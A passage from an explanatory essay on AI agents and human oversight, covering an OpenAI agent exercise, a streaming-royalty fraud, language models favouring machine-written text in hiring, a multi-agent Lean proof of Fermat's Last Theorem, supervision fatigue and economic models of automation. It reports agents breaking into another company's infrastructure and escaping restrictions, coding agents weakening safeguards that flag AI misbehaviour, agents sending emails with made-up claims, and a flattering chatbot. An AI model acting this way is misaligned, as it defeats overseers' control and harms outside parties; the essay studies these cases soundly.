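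Yet that project was still a way of passing ExploitGym. The coordinator apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found nothing there relevant to its exercise. About 95% of the agents involved were also copies of a single model with similar instructions, so their agreement is less remarkable than agreement among 700 people would be. In a later test, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. Since changing the setup could mostly remove the agents' purpose, they can't have held it very firmly. The score and the training together seem to explain nearly everything on record except a weaker kind of group purpose, in which agents adopt each other's methods and forget what those methods were for.

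Experiments could separate these explanations better than more reading of the transcripts:

- Tell some agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If they care only about the score, they should submit it and leave the board. If the group has a purpose of its own, some should stay and keep working.
- Let agents that have already passed use the board, and see whether they go on helping others when it costs them something.
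- Give the same exercises to a version of the model that never earned rewards for probing or for unauthorised notes. If training is the cause, it should mostly give up or ask for help.
- Use impossible tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI has described one case of this kind, in which an agent with a broken biology task also escaped its restrictions, so Cotra suspects that the impossibility mattered more than the subject.

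Nobody has been able to run these on the model that drove the attack, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it afterwards and barred even its own researchers from using it. Cotra thinks this was a mistake, since researchers could have learned a lot from the model in a more secure setting. OpenAI is now rewarding its models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. If later models behave better on impossible tasks, that would be some evidence for the training explanation, but it would be hard to interpret. OpenAI has also tightened its monitoring and isolation, and a model may behave well only because it detects the monitoring.

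## Songs and job applications made by machines and judged by machines

Music streaming services also rely on something like an automated scorer, software that counts how often each song plays to determine how much the musician earns. For several years Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, collected royalties without human listeners, on songs that some programs had composed and others played.

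### Four billion plays

The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, the indictment of 2024, describes how he did it. Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people, some of them abroad, to open accounts on Spotify, Apple Music and other services under invented names. At times he had as many as 10,000 of these accounts. They ran on rented computers, where a short script kept each one playing songs that he owned. In October 2017 he emailed himself the sums:

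1,040 accounts × 636 songs a day = 661,440 plays a day

661,440 plays × half a cent = $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year

An account streaming 636 songs a day has to finish one every two and a quarter minutes, without a break. Each account would have earned about $95 a month, many times the price of a subscription.

Smith's main difficulty was finding enough songs. The services watch for songs with suspiciously many plays, so he needed a huge number with a few plays each. "I can't run the bots without content", he wrote to a partner in 2019. He had tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who was soon sending him thousands of songs a week and eventually supplied hundreds of thousands. The company was to get 15% of what the songs earned or $2,000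 a month, whichever was more. "This is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'", its head said. Smith gave the files randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and credited them to artists with names like Calm Knuckles.

In February 2024 Smith boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play. The indictment alleged more than $10 million. When he pleaded guilty, he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. He entered the plea, to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, on 19 March 2026 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry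 welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). The indictment doesn't name the head of the AI company, and Music Business Worldwide noted after the plea that nobody had disclosed that person's legal status.

The money came from other musicians. A service typically sets aside a share of its revenue for royalties and divides it in proportion to plays. Suppose it has $1 million to divide and people play songs 200 million times, so each play earns half a cent. If bots add 20 million plays, each play earns about 0.45 cents, and the bots' owner takes about $91,000 that would have gone to musicians with real listeners. Smith's lawyers argued that his scheme hadn't really affected any artists. The loss to any one of them was probably too small to notice, but the losses added up to millions.

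Smith also put more than $1.3 million of the royalties into debit cards that paid for the accounts, so royalties from the bots' plays were covering their subscriptions. This loop needed outside money to keep going, even though it looks a little like an economy that runs without people. If a service paid out 70 cents of every dollar and all its subscribers were bots, a dollar spent on subscriptions would bring back 70 cents. Spending that on subscriptions would bring back 49 cents, and the next round 34. Smith made a profit because millions of real listeners were paying into the same pool.

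The scripts chose nothing, so they were agents only in the loose sense that the booksellers' programs were. Smith was the principal, and he and his partners were the beneficiaries, so the chain still had a human endpoint even though it no longer had listeners. The accounts played songs only because Smith wanted money, and they would have played the same ones even if everyone had stopped liking piano music.

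Smith's scheme already used bots in place of listeners when it began in 2017 with music by people. AI later gave him the number of songs he needed to avoid detection. A man in Denmark who received an 18-month sentence in 2024 had used bots on only 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide.

### Who hears the songs on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On the busiest days they make up more than half of all new tracks. They account for only 1 to 3% of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. It pays no royalties on plays that it identifies as fake. Nobody listens or gets paid in those cases, but the bots still run on behalf of someone who hoped to earn royalties.

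Deezer concludes that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the 85% is a share of plays and not of songs or uploaders. One person with 10,000 bots can outweigh a great many hobbyists who each made a song for a friend's birthday. (Deezer also licenses its detection software to other companies, so it has some interest in the problem looking large.)

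Some people do listen to AI music. If the 2025 fraud rate still holds, genuine plays of these tracks make up at least 0.15 to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer, including those by bots. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Having one such track in a playlist doesn't prove that its owner plays it much, but songs without a human composer can evidently find a human audience, and Smith's had none because he used bots to play them instead.

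Many of the uploads have no audience at all. In July Deezer said it would start removing AI tracks that nobody had played for at least six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. This is close to switching a process off to see who misses it. If hardly anyone complains, these songs will be a better example than Smith's of output that no person wants.

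### Programs that prefer a program's prose

Smith's bots played whatever songs he gave them, but language models now make choices for people. Several experiments have found that these models favour text written by other language models.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 write descriptions of the same items. For the products, the models worked from a list of features, without the human advertisement. For the papers, they were given everything except the abstract, and for the films, only the title and year. The researchers then gave each model a human and a machine description of the same item and asked it to choose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. They presented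 every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick the first option.

Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing who wrote each text. They judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Item | Writer of the machine text | People who chose it | Models that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
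| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, much smaller for papers, and absent for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the text. Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary. With six people per row, the human percentages could easily be off by quite a bit, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points.

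A model might be favouring its own prose in particular, or machine prose in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, went back to the experiment's published counts to find out. On average, models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than one would expect from how popular the text was and how much the model liked machine prose generally. A difference that small could be chance, and the data make anything much above 4 points unlikely. All five models liked GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest.)

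### Screening job applications

In hiring, the same preference could keep someone from getting a job. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. The model then compared its version with the applicant's and picked the stronger. Both summaries described the same person, with the same jobs and education, so only the wording differed. The researchers asked for summaries of ordinary length so that a model couldn't win by writing more.

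They report that major models show a bias of 67 to 82% against the human-written summary, after controlling for quality. The figure is the difference between two probabilities. In their regression, a bias of 82% means that when the two summaries are equally good, a model picks its own 91% of the time and the applicant's 9% of the time.

Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but a model that picks its own text over a person's may prefer machine-written text in general. A model that favours itself should also pick its own text over other models' text, and the results of that comparison were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to Llama's, while GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference for their own. This fits fairly well with Żatuchin's finding that models share preferences.

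The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote for themselves, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because the models in the experiment received only the summaries, while an employer's program would normally receive the work history as well.

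All the models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to the programs that employers use now. Żatuchin surveys more recent work, much of it on whether models favour their own answers when they grade each other, and the results conflict. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own and nine marked their own down. This is evidence against a general rule that models favour themselves, but the study didn't test whether they prefer machine-written prose to a job applicant's own.

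### Whether the machine prose is simply better

Jan Kulveit, one of Laurito's co-authors, disputes that the models prefer machine text because it is better. "Not according to people", Futurism quotes him as saying. He is right about products, where the research assistants mostly preferred the human advertisements. For papers and films, the assistants somewhat preferred GPT-4's version, so part of the models' preference there may well reflect quality. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the amount by which models choose machine text more often than people do.

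This method assumes that people can recognise whatever makes a description good, but models might notice real merits that people miss. Żatuchin cites Chen, Wei and colleagues' *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which found that on tasks with checkable answers, strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But an advertisement has no right answer of this kind. Both advertisements in Laurito's experiment were for the same product, so even if one was better written, that was no reason to think the product was better.

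An employer might reasonably care how well an applicant writes, but even a polished résumé summary is poor evidence of that if a language model wrote it.

Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. First, their regression adjusted for features such as length, tone, sentence structure and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. It could adjust only for what it measured, and a summary can do well on all these features and still be dull. Second, they had 18 people judge pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them, then checked whether models still favoured their own summaries when people had preferred the other. Only three people judged each combination of writers, at 30 pairs apiece. Together, these checks make it hard to attribute the whole preference to quality, but they leave its size uncertain.

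### What an applicant should do about it

Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for a sales job, and the employer's program shortlists 20. If everyone writes their own summary, each has a 20% chance. Suppose also that summaries written by a model have a 60% advantage, the top of Xu's range, however many applicants use a model. The first to use one has about a 32% chance. Once half the applicants use one, their chance is about 25% and everyone else's is about 15%. When only one person still writes her own summary, her chance is about 12.5%, and everyone else's is back to about 20%.

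At each stage an applicant does better by using a model, but once all of them use one, nobody is better off than at the start and everyone has paid for the model. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax". It may be small, because most models seem to have similar preferences, so an applicant needn't guess which one the employer uses. But a better model may still improve an applicant's chances. In the product experiment, every judging model chose GPT-4's descriptions at least 77% of the time and GPT-3.5's at most 76% of the time.

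People will probably also send more applications when programs make them easy to write, which gives employers another reason to screen them with a program. The applicant's program turns a list of jobs and dates into a paragraph, and the employer's program turns the paragraph into a ranking. No person writes or reads the paragraph, so the applicant's program could just as well send the list.

Employers could reduce this bias. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore who had written a summary, or had smaller models vote alongside the main one, the bias against human summaries fell by 17 to 63%. An employer who is missing good candidates has a strong reason to try these methods, but she never meets the people her program rejected, so, like the owner of the folding bike, she may not know that she has lost anything.

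### The missing audience

It matters less if no person reads a job application than if no person hears a song. An application is a means of getting a job, and few people would miss reading them. If the program picks the right person, the employer and the new employee both benefit, even though nobody read the application. People usually make songs to be heard. Smith's songs could do without listeners only because he wanted something else from them.

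Human audiences also reject bad work. Listeners would have skipped most of Smith's catalogue, and a recruiter might have liked a plain summary that a program passed over. When no person listens or reads, a song or an application only has to do well on what the program measures, and someone can use that to gain at another person's expense. Smith gained at the expense of musicians with real listeners. In hiring, an applicant who uses a model gets an interview that might have gone to someone who wrote her own application.

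Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative future in which agents trade independently, mostly with each other, and gradually push people to the margins of the economy. Their experiments support one part of this scenario, that agents prefer trading partners who write like machines. The rest would require agents that keep what they earn. At present, when a shopping assistant picks the machine-written advertisement, the money goes to the person or company selling the product, so the bias affects which sellers get paid.

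## Research and software teams made of agents, and the people who supervise them

Someone who supervises a team of programming agents can see everything they did, but there is far too much to read. In August 2026, a few dozen of Anthropic's agents wrote 13 million lines of mathematics in eleven days. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 working days to finish.

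### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

The agents had to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in a 129-page paper for specialists.

The agents divided the work on a platform called Prove2Me. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes it as a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and others could look up which parts were ready to work on. Each part had its own file, so the agents didn't interfere with each other's work. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), early attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated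 work.

Lean can check a proof, but it can't identify a false statement before agents spend days trying to prove it, so other agents usually reviewed each statement first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, shows that these reviews were fallible. On the last morning, an agent admitted that it had passed a false lemma, a minor statement needed to prove a larger one. Another agent had found a counterexample by working out a case that the reviewer had "argued instead of computed". That evening, about ninety minutes before the project ended, an agent objected to a second lemma that had passed review. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found an invalid step and decided to post a correction.

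The last open statement was proved at 10 p.m. on 17 August, and everything that depended on it closed within seconds. When an excited colleague asked in the team's chat whether the theorem was now formalised, an agent replied that the platform had only checked the pieces individually. Over the next two days the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems, built them as a single project and confirmed that the result relied on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Two outside checking programs then accepted it.

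Accounts differ on how much people directed the work. Martin writes that it relied on a researcher's direction. According to the timeline, people occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, and wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Either way, the agents were working for people, who did very little of the work themselves.

Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering. It made one agent the lead, told it to split up the problem, and told the other 999 to expect work from it. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. Each worked on its own copy of the files and submitted finished proofs to a common version, where a grader checked them. Martin reports that the team finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first. But the agents started with a list of 59 milestones and 47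 lemmas from the earlier run, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can organise themselves than that they can work out how to solve a new problem.

Programs also did much of the supervising. One checked every command before it ran, and another reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The agents had no internet access, which limited the harm they could do if both programs missed something.

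The first proof served a human purpose, because mathematicians had wanted a computer-checked proof of the theorem for years, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to learn from it. Claude itself called the proof "not readable as mathematics" in an assessment that Anthropic published. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files duplicate a statement in another file word for word. After a move to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Few people would volunteer for that job, so agents will probably maintain the proof.

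### A team without a proof checker

A lot of work has nothing like Lean to check whether it is correct. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents cooperate well when they use each other as tools, with a definite request and reply, but currently have trouble working as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

The AI Village is a public example of the second arrangement. Sage, a non-profit group, started it in April 2025. It gave several agents from different companies a computer each, a shared chat and a goal, ran them for hours on weekdays and let anyone watch. The first four agents were told to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they raised about $2,000. A later group wrote a story and got 23 people to come and hear it in a San Francisco park.

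That autumn, agents with goals such as reducing poverty and promoting a puzzle game sent about 300 emails to charities and journalists in two weeks. Sage's staff later reviewed the emails and found that most contained factual errors or made-up claims. At Christmas, an agent whose goal was to perform random acts of kindness sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited thank-you email. Pike responded furiously in public, and Sage then told the agents to stop emailing strangers.

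Those models were much weaker than today's, so the error rate is out of date, but the problem with the arrangement remains. Nobody at Sage approved the emails before they went out, and no program could distinguish good emails from bad ones, so the first people to check them were the strangers who received them. Sage was the principal and could change the rules at any time, but it relied on complaints from outside to learn that it should.

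### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

AI research is harder to check automatically than a Lean proof but easier than a charity appeal. A program can detect a crashed training run, but somebody has to judge whether the experiment was worth running.

OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement could come from people learning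 which tasks to do themselves.

With a success rate of 46%, people still have a lot to check, because an unfinished task can look finished. The amount of work agents do is also growing. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent all day checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. At the busiest point of an average day, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once.

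People at OpenAI set the research priorities and still judge which ideas and results to pursue. As evidence, OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That measure could understate the agents' part in planning, since one sentence can decide a month of work. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that for GPT-6.2 Astra the company's programming agent had helped produce key insights about training. They also criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

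Academic scientists seem to keep hold of more of the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 users of a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The scientists often asked for suggestions about what to investigate, but when they got to a specific research question they usually supplied it themselves. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. That is a sensible way to spend attention. (A scientist who asks nothing further may have checked the answer elsewhere, or not at all.)

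### Why supervision weakens with use

When agents do more of the work, people move from doing it to checking it. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes this shift in a report by OpenAI and academic partners on old scientific programs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this kind of shift might go badly.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* was about people who supervised automatic equipment in places such as chemical plants. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. They also expect operators to take over when the machine fails. But operators lose skills they don't use, and they can't keep watching a screen for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once worked the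 controls by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to agents. (Two of the three work at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.) Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them.
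2. They keep asking for approval, and people get tired and approve without looking.
3. People who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it, and newcomers never acquire it.
4. Companies treat the approvals as a sign of success and train the next model to win more of them.

They summarise the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence for these steps is uneven, and thinner for the later ones.

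A person with ten minutes to review each hour of agent work can't check all of it, so people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Some of the best measurements of approval fatigue come from medicine. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied three and a half years of electronic records from 112 primary-care clinicians, whose software reminded them of things such as overdue tests. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during the same visit. But when the clinic introduced a new reminder, responses to it didn't decline over the following months. The problem seems to have been too many reminders at once rather than gradual numbing, and designers can reduce the number. The comparison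 with agents is imperfect, because a tired programmer approves the agent's request instead of dismissing it as a tired doctor dismisses a reminder.

Anthropic has reported that users of its programming agent approve 93% of its requests. Fatigue could explain this, but the agent may also mostly ask for reasonable things. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which a simple decline in attention doesn't easily explain. To find out whether fatigue is responsible, someone would have to insert bad requests and count how many people refused them.

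The most striking study of lost skill is also medical. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without the system, some in the three months before it was introduced and some in the three months after. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. They were all experienced, so a six-point drop in so short a time is worrying. But the study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, and a change in which patients were examined without AI could explain part of the drop.

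A randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) gives firmer evidence about learning. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library and let half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The assisted group was hardly any faster at the tasks. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write everything, so the way people used it probably mattered a lot. The experiment covered a single session, whereas Anthropic says that users of its programming agent now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

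Mitchell and colleagues also rely on a study that recorded brain activity in 54 people writing essays and found weaker connections between brain regions when they used a chatbot. This mainly shows that the participants were working less hard at the time. Showing that they had lost an ability would require a later test without the chatbot, on many more people.

The fourth step is still conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call their feedback loop "potential". Something similar has happened with chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This shows that training on approval can produce a model that seeks approval, but not that tired supervisors made anything worse, and nobody seems to have traced that whole path. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that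 companies increasingly train on ratings by other models. This further reduces human correction, as they say, but it also means that a programmer's careless approval would do less damage to the next model.

### What might keep supervision working

One answer is to design better interfaces, so that agents ask less often and show people what matters. Mitchell and colleagues accept this as part of the solution, and suggest letting an agent finish a sensible unit of work before it asks for review and having people write down their own view before they see the agent's. An experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) supports the second suggestion. They gave 199 people an AI adviser on how to make meals healthier, and found that people followed its bad advice less often if the design made them think first. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance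 on bad advice, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

A supervisor could also read a random sample carefully instead of skimming everything. This works well for common faults. If one change in a hundred is bad and she reads a hundred, she has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad change. If only one in ten thousand is bad, her chance is 1%, and that rare fault may be the one that deletes a database. She can therefore use sampling to judge the quality of routine work, but she needs another safeguard against disasters, such as withholding the agent's permission to delete databases. She also has to recognise a fault when she reads it. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors to test whether reviewers still notice them, and giving reviewers a rest or retraining when they miss too many. They also propose that people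 regularly do the work without AI, which is close to what follows from Bainbridge's argument.

Another option is to have AI systems review the work and bring only disagreements to a person. The Fermat project is good evidence for this, since reviewing agents caught several false statements early, but both of the false lemmas from the last day had passed a review. If each reviewer misses one fault in ten, two reviewers with unrelated weaknesses would together miss one in a hundred, while two copies of the same model could both miss the same one in ten. The mathematicians could trust the final result because Lean doesn't share Claude's weaknesses. Bainbridge raised a similar worry about alarm systems, asking who would notice when the alarm stopped working. OpenAI disclosed such a case in October, when it said that two of its own coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour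 by AI, according to EconoTimes. AI reviewers would stay answerable to people only if the agents they review can't change them, and if people test them with planted faults too.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that organisations will let themselves lose control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people have always used limits, audits and automatic shut-offs to control powerful machines without approving every movement, and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. Companies have a strong motive to keep control because failures cost them money. Waymo, for example, is still in business, while rival self-driving car firms with worse safety records are gone.

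OpenAI's behaviour after the July attack partly supports them. OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with heavy restrictions and paused some training for two weeks. This was expensive, and it showed that the company could still stop its agents. Yet OpenAI acted only after its agents had broken into another company, which bore part of the cost. When OpenAI later restricted its most capable model for security reasons, the computing power used for that model's training and experiments fell by 59% in a week, but other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. He presumably doesn't think that a company's interest in avoiding failures is enough.

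Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly talking about principals, and Mitchell and colleagues about the people who watch the work. Both could be right. A company can keep the authority and the incentive to stop its agents while its staff get worse at noticing when it should. The consequences of a failure can improve oversight only if someone can trace the failure to its cause. Companies may also be tempted to cut staff. In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months. A team that made that trade would have fewer people to check more work.

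### When the next user is another agent

In most businesses, customers do some of the supervising. If the homeowner's new boiler doesn't heat the house, she will ring the company, however many agents took part in the sale. AI research has less of this protection because much of what it produces goes into making more AI. An agent may write a program that prepares training data for a model, and other agents may run that program and watch the training. If the program has a fault, the first person affected may be someone who uses the finished model months later and has no idea what caused the problem.

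The Fermat project is a small, harmless example. The 47 lemmas that helped the thousand agents came from the earlier team, so agents were among the first users of what other agents had proved. This was safe because Lean had checked the lemmas. OpenAI had more trouble with a set of mathematical results from an internal model, which it published on 6 October. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others that day. These results were public and somebody caught the mistake within a day, but most of the code inside an AI company is secret, and its errors can go unnoticed.

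AI companies already delegate a fair amount of this work to AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up. METR had no controlled comparison, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version.

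The chain still ends with the company, which wants a better model, and its customers, who want to use it. An agent that runs another agent's data program doesn't need the program for itself, just as the payment agent doesn't need a boiler. But each step between agents moves the work further from anyone who would notice that it was failing to serve the company or its customers. A fault in a program that tests or monitors models may also hide later faults, as the weakened safeguards at OpenAI could have done.

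OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic that suggests what that supervision might look like. Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had the authority to refuse, but whether she would have spotted a bad repair depends on how recently she had fixed a pipeline herself.

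## Economic models in which machines buy what machines produce

Customers can pay for an AI company's products because they, or the people they sell to, have an income. If machines did all the work, most people would earn no wages, so a natural objection is that an automated economy would run out of buyers. If so, nobody needs to worry about machines that produce only for each other, because their owners would go bankrupt first.

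### Who would buy the output

The analyst James van Geelen makes a popular version of this objection in an essay about "Ghost GDP", which is output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates (Fortune, 2026). *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by the economist Alex Imas, makes the objection more precise by imagining an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers use the owners' nets and ladders and spend everything they earn. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

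When somebody invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers all move to the coconut groves. They may even be better off, because fish is now cheap. Then somebody invents an automatic coconut harvester, and the workers have no jobs left, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners still want only 200 between them, so they have no reason to run the machines at full speed or build more.

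Imas also gives a numerical example. Workers receive 60% of all income and spend 90p of each extra pound, while owners spend 20p, so average spending is 62p of each extra pound. Another 38 units of spending don't depend on income, so output settles at 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. Then AI cuts the workers' share of income to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. The average falls to 23.5p. Lower prices raise the other spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output therefore drops to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

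The fall in output depends heavily on that 40, and wouldn't have happened if cheaper goods had raised it to 77. Imas thinks a real contraction is unlikely, partly because people keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and video games, and partly because governments would probably act first.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might not stop automating in time, even if they saw the problem coming. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who costs £100 with an AI system that costs £30, and the worker's lost income reduces the whole industry's sales by £35. The firm saves £70, but if it has nine equal competitors, it bears only £3.50 of the lost sales, so it automates whatever the others do. With these figures and a very large number of competitors, firms automate twice as much as would be best for their combined profits. A monopolist would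 bear the whole loss, so it wouldn't automate too much. A universal basic income would help the people who lost their jobs but wouldn't change each firm's incentive to automate. The paper finds that only a tax on automation corrects that incentive.

That is a good argument that firms could automate too much, but it doesn't show that production would stop. Wages might not disappear either. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing, but people still earn what it would cost to have computers do their work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that total wages in that model are at least as high as before.

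The biggest gap in the island story is that it leaves out what the owners do with the money they don't spend. If they invest it, their orders for machinery can replace the workers' orders for food. Imas allows for this in a second version of his model. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%, which he thinks is unrealistic unless there are many more opportunities for profitable investment. Output instead falls to about 37. The objection that investment can replace workers' spending therefore depends on whether machines that make more machines could be a profitable investment when there are few human customers.

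### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

More than a century ago, Marxists argued about whether demand could grow while human consumption shrank. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky held that it could, because a machine that replaces a worker needs fuel, oil and spare parts where the worker needed food. He imagined an economy with only one worker left. If its capitalists chose to consume less, it could use coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals ran out.

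In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, Bukharin (1925) called an economy that produces only for further production a mad utopia. In any real economy, he argued, coal goes to machine shops, the machines go to textile mills, and the mills make cloth for people to wear. A worker who dug coal only so that others could dig more coal might as well "spit at the ceiling all day long". His view of what production is for is close to Adam Smith's. His argument shows that such an economy would be pointless, but it doesn't rule out that one could run.

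Rosa Luxemburg made a better objection in *The Accumulation of Capital*. She argued that Tugan-Baranovsky's only proof was a set of sums that came out right, and that growth of that kind could continue for as long as the "ink and paper do not run out". Answering her requires knowing the conditions under which machines could reproduce themselves, and whether real industries meet them.

### People and machines on the same footing

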